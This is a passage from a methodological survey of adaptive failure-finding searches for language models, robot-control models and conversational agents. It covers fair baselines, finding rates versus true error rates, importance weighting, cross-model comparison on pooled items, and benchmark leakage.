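Llama 3.1 8B failed 80% of the questions in ProbeLLM's search. This doesn't show how much the search helped, because GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and might have written equally hard ones without it. To measure the gain, a tester has to repeat the test without the search and compare the failure rates.

### A fair comparison

The tree search and the baseline should differ only in how they choose the next item, with the same generator, instructions, tools, verifier and budget. A generator that can search the web may write harder questions than one that can't, and a search that tries many versions of a question will find more failures than a baseline that tries one, as in *Adaptive Distraction*.

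The budget should include the questions asked before the search begins. If a model passes 95% of a benchmark, ProbeLLM needs about 200 questions to find ten failures to start from. Suppose it then finds 200 failures in 500 probes. By ProbeLLM's own count, its finding rate (failures divided by probes) is 40%. If the first 200 questions and their ten failures are included, the rate is 210 out of 700, or 30%.

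People should also check some failures from each run without knowing which run each came from. In the earlier example with one wrong formula, the UCB rule recorded more failures than an equal split (58 versus 37) but fewer real ones (18 versus 27).

Testing a tree search takes three runs: one with random probing, one with the UCB rule on a flat list, and one with the tree. The gap between the first two runs shows how much choosing adaptively helps, and the gap between the last two shows how much the tree adds.

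### When adaptive choice can help

Suppose a test covers 20 areas. The target model fails 40% of items in two of them and 2% in the other 18, so its average failure rate is 5.8%. Random probing finds about 12 failures in 200 probes:

$$200 \times \frac{2 \times 0.40 + 18 \times 0.02}{20} = 11.6$$

An adaptive tester could spend 100 probes on trying each area five times and the other 100 on the two weak areas. This finds about 46:

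$$100 \times 0.058 + 100 \times 0.40 = 45.8$$

The second figure assumes that the tester identifies both weak areas, but five probes per area often aren't enough for that. The model passes all five in a given weak area 8% of the time and fails exactly one 26% of the time, while one or two of the strong areas usually have a failure too. A tester who picks the two areas with the most failures, breaking ties at random, finds about 38 failures on average, which is still more than three times as many as random probing finds.

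If the model fails 5.8% of items in every area, both methods find 11.6 failures and the gain is zero. As long as the areas' failure rates stay fixed, the ratio of failures found by any method of choosing areas to those found by random probing cannot exceed the highest failure rate divided by the average. In the example, this limit is 0.40 / 0.058, or about 6.9. If the average failure rate is already 95%, the limit is at most 1.05, because no area's failure rate can exceed 100%.

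### Three ways to count the gain

The answer for the same example depends on what the tester counts. For this table, we assume that each probe costs $0.10 and that the adaptive tester finds both weak areas.

| | Random probing | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 200 probes | 12 | 46 |
| Cost per failure | $1.72 | $0.44 |
| Areas with at least one failure | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The adaptive tester finds four times as many failures but in fewer areas, because half of its probes go to only two areas. If each area has its own failure mode, a developer who wants a list of different weaknesses would do better with random probing.

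The cost of each probe can also change the result, because an adaptive search may need a second model to plan each step. In the example, the adaptive search costs less per failure found until each of its probes costs about four times as much as a random one.

### Evaluation-as-Search

The most informative comparison comes from Evaluation-as-Search, the method that Khairy and colleagues at Microsoft developed for meeting assistants. These assistants are language models that answer questions about a meeting from its transcript. Each round of the search has five steps:

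1. A planner reviews the earlier questions and scores, then proposes ten strategies. Each one names a reasoning demand, such as remembering who said something, and gives the generator some guidance. The planner keeps notes from round to round but never sees the transcript, so it can't fix on a striking passage.
2. The generator turns each strategy into a question about a specific part of the transcript. It knows which parts earlier questions covered.
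3. A checking step rejects questions that the transcript can't answer, that ask for opinions or speculation, or that no participant would naturally ask. A filter removes near-copies of earlier questions.
4. The assistant answers, and an evaluator called MARC scores the answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness. A score of 3 or less on either scale counts as a failure.
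5. The results go back to the planner.

A full search runs for 20 rounds, or at most 200 probes. GPT-5.2 does all the work except answering the questions.

The planner's strategies use three operators. *Exploration* tries a demand that the search has rarely tested, and is the only operator used in the first round. *Refinement* retests a demand that has already caused failures, using another part of the transcript. For example, if the assistant named the wrong person as the source of an objection, the next question could be about who raised a different objection. *Mutation* moves on from a demand that has produced no failures, or only near misses.

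A scoreboard guides the planner by giving each demand a UCB score, with the constant set to 1. A failure earns a reward of 1 and a near miss earns 0.5. At this setting, the bonus for rarely tried demands strongly affects the score. After 200 probes in total, a demand with 10 probes gets a bonus of 0.73. A demand with an average reward 0.15 higher would have the same score with 16 probes, so the scoreboard steers the planner towards an almost even spread. It also marks a demand as "dead" after four probes without a failure. A demand that the assistant fails 20% of the time has a 41% chance of being marked dead after its first four probes.

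MARC receives only the transcript, the question and the answer, so the planner's expectations can't influence the score it gives. Khairy and colleagues tested it on 90 answers that three Claude Sonnet 4 judges had also rated. By those ratings, 85% of the failures MARC flagged were real, and it caught 81% of all failures. When they planted one error in each of 239 good answers, MARC caught 92% of the errors overall but only 79% of the errors that changed a number.

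### Removing one part at a time

Khairy and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time. They ran each version three times on each of five transcripts, using up to 200 probes per run and 3,000 per version.

| Version | Finding rate | Change in points | p-value | Tokens per failure | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 7.1% | | | 2.14 million | 34.5 |
| Random demands, no planner | 2.9% | −4.2 | 0.006 | 5.27 million | 14.6 |
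| No UCB scoreboard | 6.2% | −0.9 | 0.238 | 2.27 million | 33.1 |
| Faithfulness score only | 5.2% | −1.9 | 0.004 | 3.86 million | 34.1 |
| All 200 questions written at once | 4.5% | −2.6 | 0.001 | 3.93 million | 6.1 |
| One question per round | 6.5% | −0.7 | 0.379 | 3.05 million | 153.3 |

The full system's finding rate is about 2.5 times that of the version with random demands. A standard formula gives the number of probes that each version needs to detect such a difference:

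$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two finding rates and $\bar{p}$ is their average. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For rates of 7.1% and 2.9%, the formula gives about 420 probes per version. A single run with 200 probes per version would detect the difference only about half the time. The formula assumes independent probes, so a search that returns to the same weakness needs more.

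The experiment was large enough to show that the planner helps, but too small to show whether the UCB scoreboard does. Detecting a drop from 7.1% to 6.2% would take about 12,000 probes per version. The 95% confidence interval for the scoreboard's effect, calculated from the differences on the five transcripts, runs from a loss of 0.9 percentage points to a gain of 2.6.

The 2.5-fold gain also depends on a weak baseline, random demands, which have a finding rate of 2.9%. Writing all 200 questions at once has a finding rate of 4.5% even without feedback, and the full system's gain over that method is only 1.6-fold.

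Removing the planner deprives the generator of both feedback and guidance on what to ask. A better test would keep the planner but give it shuffled results. If it still found weak spots at the same rate, the guidance would explain the gain, and if the rate dropped, the feedback would.

Khairy and colleagues argue that the gain comes from learning, because the two versions started about level and by round 15 the full system had found 3.5 times as many failures as the other. Both averaged between 0.3 and 0.7 failures in the first round. But that round covers only about 150 probes per version, which at those rates would produce between 5 and 10 failures, so one version could have started with twice the other's failure rate without anyone being able to tell. The growing gap suggests that feedback helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

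The version that scores only faithfulness no longer counts incomplete answers as failures, so its finding rate would probably drop even if the questions were the same. It therefore isn't a comparison of search methods.

### Tokens, minutes and kinds of failure

The full system uses the fewest tokens per failure because planning finds more failures and adds relatively few tokens. Marking the answers accounts for most of the tokens in every version.

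The result is very different when time is the limit. If every run makes all 200 probes, the full system finds about 0.41 failures per minute and random demands find 0.40. Writing all the questions at once yields 1.5 per minute, although those failures are slightly milder. A tester in a hurry could therefore write a large set of questions at once and run them in parallel.

The experiment doesn't compare how many kinds of failure each version finds. Khairy and colleagues sorted the failures from their larger study of 20 transcripts and three assistants into eight categories. The three largest were confident readings of ambiguous remarks (27%), unsupported counts or claims of completeness (17%) and statements attributed to the wrong person (16%). Counting these categories for each version would show whether the planner finds new weaknesses or mostly repeats a few. It may well repeat them, because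 refinement returns to demands that have already caused failures.

The failure counts also depend on MARC. If it wrongly flags 2% of good answers in both versions, the true failure rates would be about 5.2% for the full system and 0.9% for random demands, a nearly sixfold gain. But if the planner has learned to produce questions whose answers MARC tends to mark wrongly, the real gain is smaller than the measured gain. Human checks of equal samples from both versions would distinguish between these possibilities.

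The 7.1% is also higher than the finding rate for GPT-5.2-chat across all 20 transcripts, which was 5.2%. Only one of the five transcripts comes from a parliamentary session, the type of meeting with the fewest failures.

### Robot models

In robotics, a simulator can often check whether an attempt succeeded, which removes most of the doubt about the verifier. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) tested four models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. An attempt succeeded if the robot grasped and lifted the target object, such as a carrot or a sponge. The test scenes varied in the object used (one of seven), its position and its orientation.

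The method trains a small prediction model on the scenes tried so far and uses it to choose the next one. In one version, the search generates random candidates, sorts them by how different they are from earlier scenes, and runs the first one predicted to fail. A second version scores each candidate by combining its predicted chance of failure with its difference from earlier scenes. The weight on predicted failure rises during the test, up to a maximum of 0.85.

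Kanwal and colleagues compared these methods with random scenes and with a baseline that always picks the candidate most different from earlier scenes. They ran each method ten times on each robot model, with 200 scenes per run. The table shows the percentage of scenes that each model failed.

| Robot model | Random scenes | Most different scenes | Best guided method | Guided / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
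| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 60.0 | 1.6 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 65.3 | 1.8 |
| π0 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 73.7 | 1.4 |
| OpenVLA 7B | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.5 | 1.02 |

Choosing scenes for variety alone added at most 1.5 points over random choice. The predictions produced almost all of the gain on the first three models. OpenVLA fails nearly every scene, so there was almost no room to improve on random choice.

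This is the clearest evidence that results from earlier probes can help a tester find more failures. For EO-1 and GR00T, the best method sorts random candidates and differs from the variety baseline only in using the predictions. For π0 and OpenVLA, the best method uses combined scores and also generates some candidates near earlier failures, so part of its gain may come from the different candidates. The table also shows the best of several guided methods for each robot model, which slightly exaggerates the gain.

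On GR00T, the guided search found 83% more failures than random sampling, but the failures were only slightly more varied. They occurred at 83.0% of workspace positions, compared with 78.2% for random sampling.

Results are also easier to predict for scenes than for written questions. A scene is a short list of numbers, and scenes with similar numbers often have the same result, while questions with similar wording may differ widely in difficulty, as the internet topic search suggested.

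### Conversational agents

A search can save effort without finding more failures. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested customer service agents that must follow a company's policies. The system first talks to the agent and extracts statements about its rules, for example that all flights in one reservation must have the same cabin class. It then combines a statement with one of 91 instructions for changing a test, such as leaving out a required detail.

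In one experiment, 126 statements and 91 instructions made 11,466 possible pairs, but a run could try only 400. Many pairs make no sense, such as an instruction to set a number to zero paired with a rule about cabin classes. The system therefore picks the statement least similar to those already used and uses a bandit algorithm to choose the instruction.

The bandit's reward favours tests that the agent passes. Lin and colleagues chose this because they assume that the agent usually follows its policy, so a failed test is often faulty. The search therefore looks for valid tests of many different rules, and an instruction that exposes a real fault in the agent receives less reward.

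The table compares the bandit with two alternatives, using averages over three runs with a target of 50 tests each. The uniform version picks pairs at random. The fixed ranking uses the method's initial preferences among instructions without updating them from results.

| | Bandit | Uniform choice | Fixed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attempts to write 50 tests** | | | |
| Airline agent | 52.0 | 74.7 | 54.7 |
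| Retail agent | 52.8 | 70.5 | 51.8 |
| **Valid tests (%)** | | | |
| Airline agent | 91.8 | 90.5 | 83.8 |
| Retail agent | 88.3 | 87.6 | 85.6 |
| **Valid tests marked as failed** | | | |
| Airline agent | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Retail agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The bandit needed 25% to 30% fewer attempts than uniform choice but didn't find more failures. Nearly all of the saving came from avoiding pairs that didn't make sense. The fixed ranking saved about as many attempts, so most of the saving came from the initial preferences rather than from learning during the run. Learning may have improved the validity of the airline tests, although three runs are too few to be sure.

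Lin and colleagues also compared complete sets of tests by planting faults in the agents. For each fault, they rewrote one passage of the policy so that the agent would behave differently. The tester knows how many planted faults there are to find, but can't know this for an agent's natural faults. AgentEval, an earlier method, builds its tests from a map of the agent's conversations. The direct baseline uses a language model to write tests straight from the recorded conversations.

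| | AdaT² | AgentEval | Direct baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline: tests | 300 | 90 | 126 |
| Airline: faults found, out of 8 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Retail: tests | 276 | 83 | 83 |
| Retail: faults found, out of 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

AdaT² found the most faults, but it had more than three times as many tests as AgentEval. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller set is likely to find fewer faults. On the original agents, AdaT²'s 1,176 tests across four domains exposed 12 failures that an expert confirmed, or about 1.0 per 100 tests, while AgentEval's 350 tests exposed 6, or about 1.7 per 100. These counts are too small to rank the two methods, but they give no evidence that AdaT² finds more failures per test. To compare the methods on equal numbers of tests, one could repeatedly draw 90 tests at random from AdaT²'s airline set and average the number of faults each draw finds.

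### ProbeLLM against other methods

Huang and colleagues compared ProbeLLM with two earlier methods, using GPT-5.2 as the generator and Llama 3.1 8B as the target. AutoDetect asks ordinary benchmark questions, has a language model identify the topics behind the worst answers, and then writes harder questions on those topics. PAIR is an adversarial prompting method. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama failed.

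| | AutoDetect | PAIR | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 45 | 35 | 75 |
| MBPP | 46 | 38 | 90 |
| MMLU | 67 | 46 | 86 |
| SuperGLUE | 38 | 44 | 71 |
| TruthfulQA | 56 | 40 | 78 |
| Average | 50 | 41 | 80 |

The differences are large, but they don't isolate the effect of the tree search. ProbeLLM starts each tree from questions the target model has already failed, while the other methods start from ordinary benchmark questions. Huang and colleagues also credit web search and Python for the higher quality of ProbeLLM's questions, so these tools may explain part of the gap. They ran each baseline 200 times and gave ProbeLLM 100 probes per benchmark, but don't show that these budgets match.

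The methods also have different goals. PAIR was designed to achieve a high attack success rate, and its final rate was between 90% and 99%. Huang and colleagues describe the comparison as a reference rather than a strict contest.

ProbeLLM also left 37% of the failures it found outside any cluster, compared with 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR. Some of this difference comes from ProbeLLM's design, because failures on variations of the same question easily form a cluster. A random baseline that also wrote a few variations on each failure would show how much the search adds.

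### Clusters from fixed benchmarks

The comparison with fixed benchmarks uses the number of failure clusters instead of the failure rate.

| | Fixed benchmarks: clusters | Average size | ProbeLLM: clusters | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 30.3 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60.3 | 19 | 12.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114.0 | 11 | 13.6 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25.0 | 18 | 10.6 |

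ProbeLLM found more clusters than the fixed benchmarks without finding more clustered failures. For Llama, multiplying the number of clusters by their average size gives about 241 clustered failures from the fixed benchmarks and 239 from ProbeLLM. For Claude, ProbeLLM found fewer clustered failures (149 compared with 228) but more than five times as many clusters.

The clusters may reflect how each method produces questions. Questions in the same benchmark share a format, so the few large clusters may partly correspond to the five benchmarks. ProbeLLM writes several variations on one question, which can create a small cluster around it. More clusters may therefore mean finer grouping rather than more weaknesses.

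Huang and colleagues also mixed equal numbers of failures from ProbeLLM and fixed benchmarks, then clustered them. Few clusters contained failures from both, and many contained only ProbeLLM's. They conclude that ProbeLLM finds failure modes that fixed benchmarks miss. But GPT-5.2 wrote all of ProbeLLM's questions, and its style could also explain why they clustered separately. If questions that GPT-5.2 wrote without any search formed the same new clusters, the difference would come from the generator rather than the search.

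### The missing comparison

None of the studies in the table below compares tree search with a flat bandit that uses the same generator, verifier and budget. Such a comparison would need about 390 independent probes per version to detect a difference between finding rates of 40% and 50%. At ProbeLLM's prices, testing three versions with 500 probes each would cost less than $150 for one target model, and running the whole experiment five times would cost less than $750.

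| Study | Random or non-adaptive baseline with the same generator? | Does it isolate the tree search? |
|---|---|---|
| Khairy and colleagues, meeting assistants | Yes, both | No tree; tests the UCB scoreboard |
| Kanwal and colleagues, robot models | Yes, both | No tree |
| Lin and colleagues, conversational agents | Yes, both | No tree; compares several bandits |
| Internet topic search | Yes, random | No tree |
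| AutoBencher | Yes, questions written without earlier results | No tree |
| Dynamic Boundary Evaluation | No, only items of medium difficulty | No tree |
| Aircraft collision tests | Yes, random simulation with equal computing time | No |
| *Adaptive Distraction* | Partly: one rewrite per question, not equal effort | Partly: removes terms from the value formula but keeps the tree |
| PrismBench, 2025 version | No | No |
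| ProbeLLM, conference version | No, only AutoDetect, PAIR and fixed benchmarks | No |

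## Reading the scores and comparing models

A finding rate depends on both the search and the target model. It isn't the chance that the model will get a question wrong in normal use, and a lower rate doesn't always mean a better model.

### From a finding rate to an error rate

In the earlier example of 20 equally common areas, the target model fails 40% of items in two areas and 2% in the other 18. The tester probes each area five times, then runs another 100 probes on the two weak areas.

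| | Probes | Expected failures | Failure rate | Share of use | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak areas | 110 | 44 | 40% | 10% | 4.0 points |
| Other 18 areas | 90 | 1.8 | 2% | 90% | 1.8 points |
| All | 200 | 45.8 | 22.9% | 100% | 5.8% |

The finding rate is about 23%, but the model's true average is 5.8%. The weak areas make up a tenth of the subject and got more than half of the probes. Averaging the rates by area recovers the true figure:

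$$\hat{R} = \sum_h w_h \frac{f_h}{n_h}$$

Here $w_h$ is area $h$'s share of use, $n_h$ is the number of probes there and $f_h$ is the number of failures.

The correction requires known weights. If each weak area made up 1% of use instead of 5%, the same test results would give an average of 2.8%, and at 15% each, the average would be 13.4%. A tester without usage records can report the average under two or three plausible sets of weights.

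It also requires probes in every area. An untested area that makes up 10% of use could add anything from 0 to 10 points to the average. ProbeLLM has no list of areas, so a tester can't convert its error rates into an average this way.

Even with both conditions met, the area failure rates are slightly biased if early results decide where the tester probes next. If the model passes the first five probes in a weak area by luck, that area gets no more, and its recorded failure rate stays at zero. An area with unusually many early failures gets 50 more probes, which correct its rate. If the tester adds probes to the two areas with the most early failures, the estimated average is about 5% instead of 5.8%. The first 100 probes, five per area, give an unbiased estimate by themselves, with a standard error of 2.0 percentage points.

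### Weighting by the chance of selection

Active testing corrects for this bias by recording how likely each choice was. The tester draws items from a fixed pool with unequal probabilities and gives less weight to items that had a high chance of selection. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use an estimator called LURE:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m \ell_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{(N-M)(1-r_m)}{(N-m)\,r_m}$$

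The tester tries $M$ of the $N$ items in the pool. For the $m$-th item tried, $\ell_m$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and $r_m$ is the probability with which the tester chose it, divided by its probability if all remaining items were equally likely. If they are equally likely, $r_m$ and every weight equal 1. When the tester tries 100 items from a pool of 1,000, the first item gets a weight of 0.28 if it was five times as likely to be chosen as under equal chances, and 4.6 if it was a fifth as likely. *Active Testing* (2021) found that without the weights, the estimates clearly overstate a model's error.

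The UCB rule gives the top-scoring option a probability of 1 and every other option 0, which provides no usable weights, so the tester has to add some randomness. In the example with 20 areas, the tester could toss a coin before each probe, picking at random from all 20 areas on heads and from the two weak areas on tails. Each weak area then has a 27.5% chance of being picked and each of the others 2.5%, compared with 5% under equal chances. A failure in a weak area therefore counts for 5/27.5, or 0.18, and a failure elsewhere counts for 5/2.5, or 2. With 44 expected failures in the weak areas and 1.8 elsewhere, the weighted total is 44 × 0.18 + 1.8 × 2, or 11.6 failures in 200 probes, which is 5.8%.

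The random share can't be too small. If only 1% of the probes were random, each failure found outside the weak areas would count as 100 failures. In most runs the tester would find no such failure and estimate a failure rate of about 4%. In about 4% of runs the tester would find one, and the estimate would jump to about 54%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in real data. When the search had covered few of a model's known failures, the weighted estimates fell far below the true count, or far above it if one rare failure dominated.

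A tester who uses enough random probes can look for failures and still estimate the average well. The table compares three ways of dividing 200 probes, assuming the tester already knows which areas are weak.

| | Probes per weak area | Probes per other area | Expected failures | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 10 | 10 | 12 | 1.4 points |
| Most precise split | 28 | 8 | 25 | 1.2 points |
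| Failure-seeking split | 55 | 5 | 46 | 1.4 points |

The failure-seeking split finds almost four times as many failures as the equal split and estimates the average just as precisely. The middle row uses Neyman allocation, which assigns probes to each area in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results.

### Recent work on active testing

Berrada and colleagues used a second language model to predict which items the target would do badly on. On text classification, this typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. A model with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of one with 70 billion. The method did poorly on one dataset with many incorrect labels, another example of how faulty items can mislead an adaptive test. The researchers also estimated the error from a single run, but their 95% intervals contained the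 true value only 88% of the time.

The approach doesn't transfer easily to longer answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that weighting single items did no better than random sampling on tasks with longer answers. When the second model wrongly predicted that an item would be easy for the target, that item got a very large weight. They instead grouped items by how much the second model's answers varied and averaged the results by group, much like the averaging by area above. This saved an average of 22.9% of the labelling budget.

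Predictions that take little compute can also reduce the error directly. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) use a second model to predict the answer to every item in the pool, and correct those predictions with the real results. With a fixed correction strength, the estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are poor. They tested this on image and tabular data, not on language models.

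*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a search for weak spots. The researchers turned grade-school maths problems into templates with about 100,000 versions each, varying the names and numbers. Their search learned which values caused failures, sampled those more often, and then weighted the results to represent the full set. For one template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model answers than random sampling for the same precision. It could also distinguish between models with accuracy above 99.9%. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061%.

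These savings depend on having a complete list of possible questions, which the templates provide but a generator that writes open-ended questions does not. With that list, the researchers know each version's normal share and can give every version some chance of selection.

### Two models, two tests

When a search runs separately on two models, they get different questions, and the finding rate partly measures how concentrated each model's failures are. Suppose model A has the two weak areas from the example and model B fails 10% of items in every area. The adaptive test records about 23% failures for A and 10% for B, even though A's average failure rate across all areas is lower (5.8% against 10%).

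The same applies to ProbeLLM's error rates, so the gap between GPT-oss-20b (37%) and Grok 4.1 Fast (40%) doesn't show which model is more reliable.

Khairy and colleagues got a clearer order when they ran Evaluation-as-Search, their planner-guided method, separately on three meeting assistants with the same 20 transcripts and the same budget. The finding rates were 5.2% for GPT-5.2-chat, 10.1% for GPT-4.1 and 15.3% for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5.2-chat had the lowest rate on 17 of the 20 transcripts, so it is probably the most reliable of the three, but GPT-4.1 mini doesn't necessarily make three times as many mistakes as GPT-5.2-chat in real meetings.

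### One pool for every model: MeetingProbe

A tester can make the comparison fairer by pooling the questions from all the searches and giving every model the same pool. Khairy and colleagues published their pool as MeetingProbe, which contains 1,047 failures and 1,962 questions that the assistants answered well. They gave each failed question to the other assistants and to two models that had taken no part in the search. The table shows the percentage of these questions that each model failed and the number of failures from each search.

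| | Found with GPT-5.2-chat (177) | Found with GPT-4.1 (349) | Found with GPT-4.1 mini (523) | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | own | 20 | 17 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54 | 52 | 44 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51 | own | 33 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65 | 67 | 62 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54 | 53 | own | 76.4 |

In the last column, DeepSeek ranks above GPT-4.1 and Llama above GPT-4.1 mini. But the column's figures are consistent only if each assistant fails 100% of the questions from its own search. Both rankings reverse when each assistant is scored only on questions from the other two searches. GPT-4.1 then fails about 38% and DeepSeek 47%, while GPT-4.1 mini fails 53% and Llama 66%.

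The evaluator, MARC, runs on GPT-5.2 and may be more lenient with GPT models, so the reversed order isn't certain either. When comparing two models on pooled questions, a tester should leave out the questions found by searching for either model's weak spots.

Failures transfer unevenly between models. The weaker GPT models fail 51% to 54% of the questions found with GPT-5.2-chat, while GPT-5.2-chat fails only 17% to 20% of the questions found with them. Khairy and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest model, fails on subtle questions that no model handles, but the weaker models pass almost half of those questions.

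Different failure rates are enough to explain the asymmetry. If two models answer the same questions, the share that both fail is the same whichever model you start from. Starting from GPT-5.2-chat, that share is 54% of 5.2%, or 2.8%. Starting from GPT-4.1 mini, it is 17% of 15.3%, or 2.6%. The two figures almost match, even though the models didn't answer the same questions in their searches.

All five models fail 124 of the questions, or 11.8%. If the models failed independently of each other within each group of questions, only about 38 shared failures would be expected, so these questions have something in common. Khairy and colleagues recommend them as an especially hard test. They may also include many of the faulty questions and marking errors. About 15% of the failures MARC flagged in its validation test were false, and 15% of the full set of questions would be 157. Anyone planning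 to use the 124 questions as a benchmark should read them all first.

A pool containing only questions that earlier models failed also can't show where a new model has become worse. To detect this, the tester needs to include some questions that those models passed.

### Are the items unfair to the model that shaped them?

Researchers raised this objection before language models could write their own tests. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, removed the items that were easy for one model and then tested 18 models on the rest. They did this on four datasets, using each of the 18 models in turn as the filter. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when it was the filter, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed from filter to filter.

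Stronger filters left more items on which human annotators disagreed. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the strongest filter, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. When scores are this close together, a few items can change the ranking, so chance may explain some of its instability.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) adds that such items can overemphasize rare events. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found that someone can also reverse rankings deliberately, by making small word changes aimed at particular models.

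One response is to use many models. *Dynabench* (2021), which describes a platform where people write questions to fool a model, recommends using several model types at once and adding ordinary questions that weren't written to fool one. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured how much a larger group helps. In Li's experiments, a panel of models answers each programming task, and the benchmark keeps the tasks that fewer than half the models solve. A model's vote on which tasks to keep can never raise its own score if the same answers determine both. Its vote lowered its score by an average of 4.07 points in a panel of eight and 0.39 points in a panel of 96.

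A large panel doesn't remove every bias. In a panel of eight voters, members lost 1.24 points even when Li scored them on answers to another version of the prompts. When half of the panel came from one model family, other models in that family lost 0.66 points, even though they hadn't voted. According to Phang and colleagues, combining filters wouldn't solve the problem of disputed items either.

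Some benchmark developers look for bias by comparing model families. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared the five families that helped filter its questions with models from other families. Its developers attribute the higher scores of two filtering families to better safety training. Unlike Li's method, which scores the same model with and without that model's vote, this kind of comparison can't separate ability from the effect of the filter.

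The objection matters when ranking models, but not when a developer wants to find and fix one model's mistakes, because the search is meant to produce questions that are unusually hard for that model.

### Putting models on one scale

Models can be compared on different test items if the difficulty of each item is known on a shared, calibrated scale. If model A passes half of the items at difficulty 1 and model B passes half of those at difficulty 2, both score 50%, but B's ability is one unit higher. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, by Wang and colleagues, makes such comparisons by placing new items on a scale set by nine reference models.

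Scores on the scale can also be unfair if they are based on items chosen to expose a model's weaknesses. DeepSeek's boundary items for harmful requests were much harder for it than the scale predicted, so an estimate based only on those items would put its ability 1.6 units too low. To compare models overall, a tester should estimate ability from items chosen without regard to the model's weaknesses and report the extra failures separately.

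### Variation between runs

An adaptive search can give very different results for the same model, because chance results in the early probes affect all the later ones. In the example with 20 areas, the finding rate is about 23% if the tester identifies both weak areas, 13% if only one, and 3% if neither.

Results from real searches vary as well. For one research meeting, Khairy and colleagues report a finding rate of 3.6% for GPT-5.2-chat. In their comparison of search versions, the full system averaged 7.2% over three runs on the same meeting. They don't name the target model in the tables for that comparison, so readers can't tell whether the difference comes from chance or from testing a different model.

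The reported spread is also hard to interpret. For the version without the UCB scoreboard, the paper gives a standard deviation of 1.0 points across 15 runs. But that version's averages on the five transcripts range from 3.4% to 10.1%, which by itself implies a standard deviation of at least 2.2 points. A paper should state whether its figure describes variation between runs, between transcripts or between averages. The most direct way to measure variation between runs is to repeat the whole search several times on the same material.

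### What to report

| Detail | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Starting items, random seeds and number of runs | Different starting points lead to different weak spots |
| Budget, including probes made before the search | Leaving out the starting questions can raise a finding rate from 30% to 40%, as in the earlier example |
| Generator, its instructions and its tools | Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31% of ProbeLLM's questions with one generator and 56% with another |
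| Verifier and its error rate | False failures make up a larger share of the total for strong models |
| Target model's version, temperature and length limit | A model can fail only because it runs out of space |
| Stopping rule | Some rules raise the finding rate |
| Every probe, with its area and chance of selection | Others can then reweight the results |
| Models whose answers shaped the items | Readers can treat their scores separately |

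The stopping rule can bias the measured failure rate by a surprising amount. Suppose a model fails 5% of items at random. A tester who stops at the first failure and divides failures by probes will report 16% on average, because some runs end after only a few probes. Stopping at the tenth failure reduces the bias to about half a percentage point, and using a fixed number of independent probes eliminates it.

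Huang and colleagues give ProbeLLM's settings only in its code and documentation, which can change after publication. Khairy and colleagues print their settings in the paper, including the UCB constant and the threshold for rejecting similar questions. Printed settings are easier to check years later, but a tester should also save the questions, since the generator may no longer be available.

### Publishing the failures and training on them

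Once published, the items become a fixed benchmark and can leak into training data. Removing suspected leaks only partly fixes this. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) describes a detector that misses about 14% of leaked items when it wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Suppose half of 1,000 items have leaked, and a model answers all of those correctly but only 60% of the others. After filtering, 70 leaked and 450 clean items remain, and the model still scores 65%. The remaining items may also be easier or harder than the original set, so the score is no longer for the same test.

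A tester can publish half the items and keep the other half private. If a later model does much better on the published half, its training data probably included those items. With 500 items in each half and scores near 50%, a gap would have to exceed about six points to be unlikely to arise by chance.

Training on the failures creates a similar problem, even when it works as well as it did for ProbeLLM. Suppose a developer reduces the failure rate in the two weak areas from 40% to 2%. The model now passes about 98% of the questions it had failed there, but its average failure rate has fallen only from 5.8% to 2%. To measure the improvement, the developer needs new questions from all 20 areas. The developer can then run a new search for weaknesses that the training missed or introduced. The old failures are still useful for checking that later versions don't repeat the same mistakes, and *Dynabench*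 recommends keeping earlier rounds for this reason.
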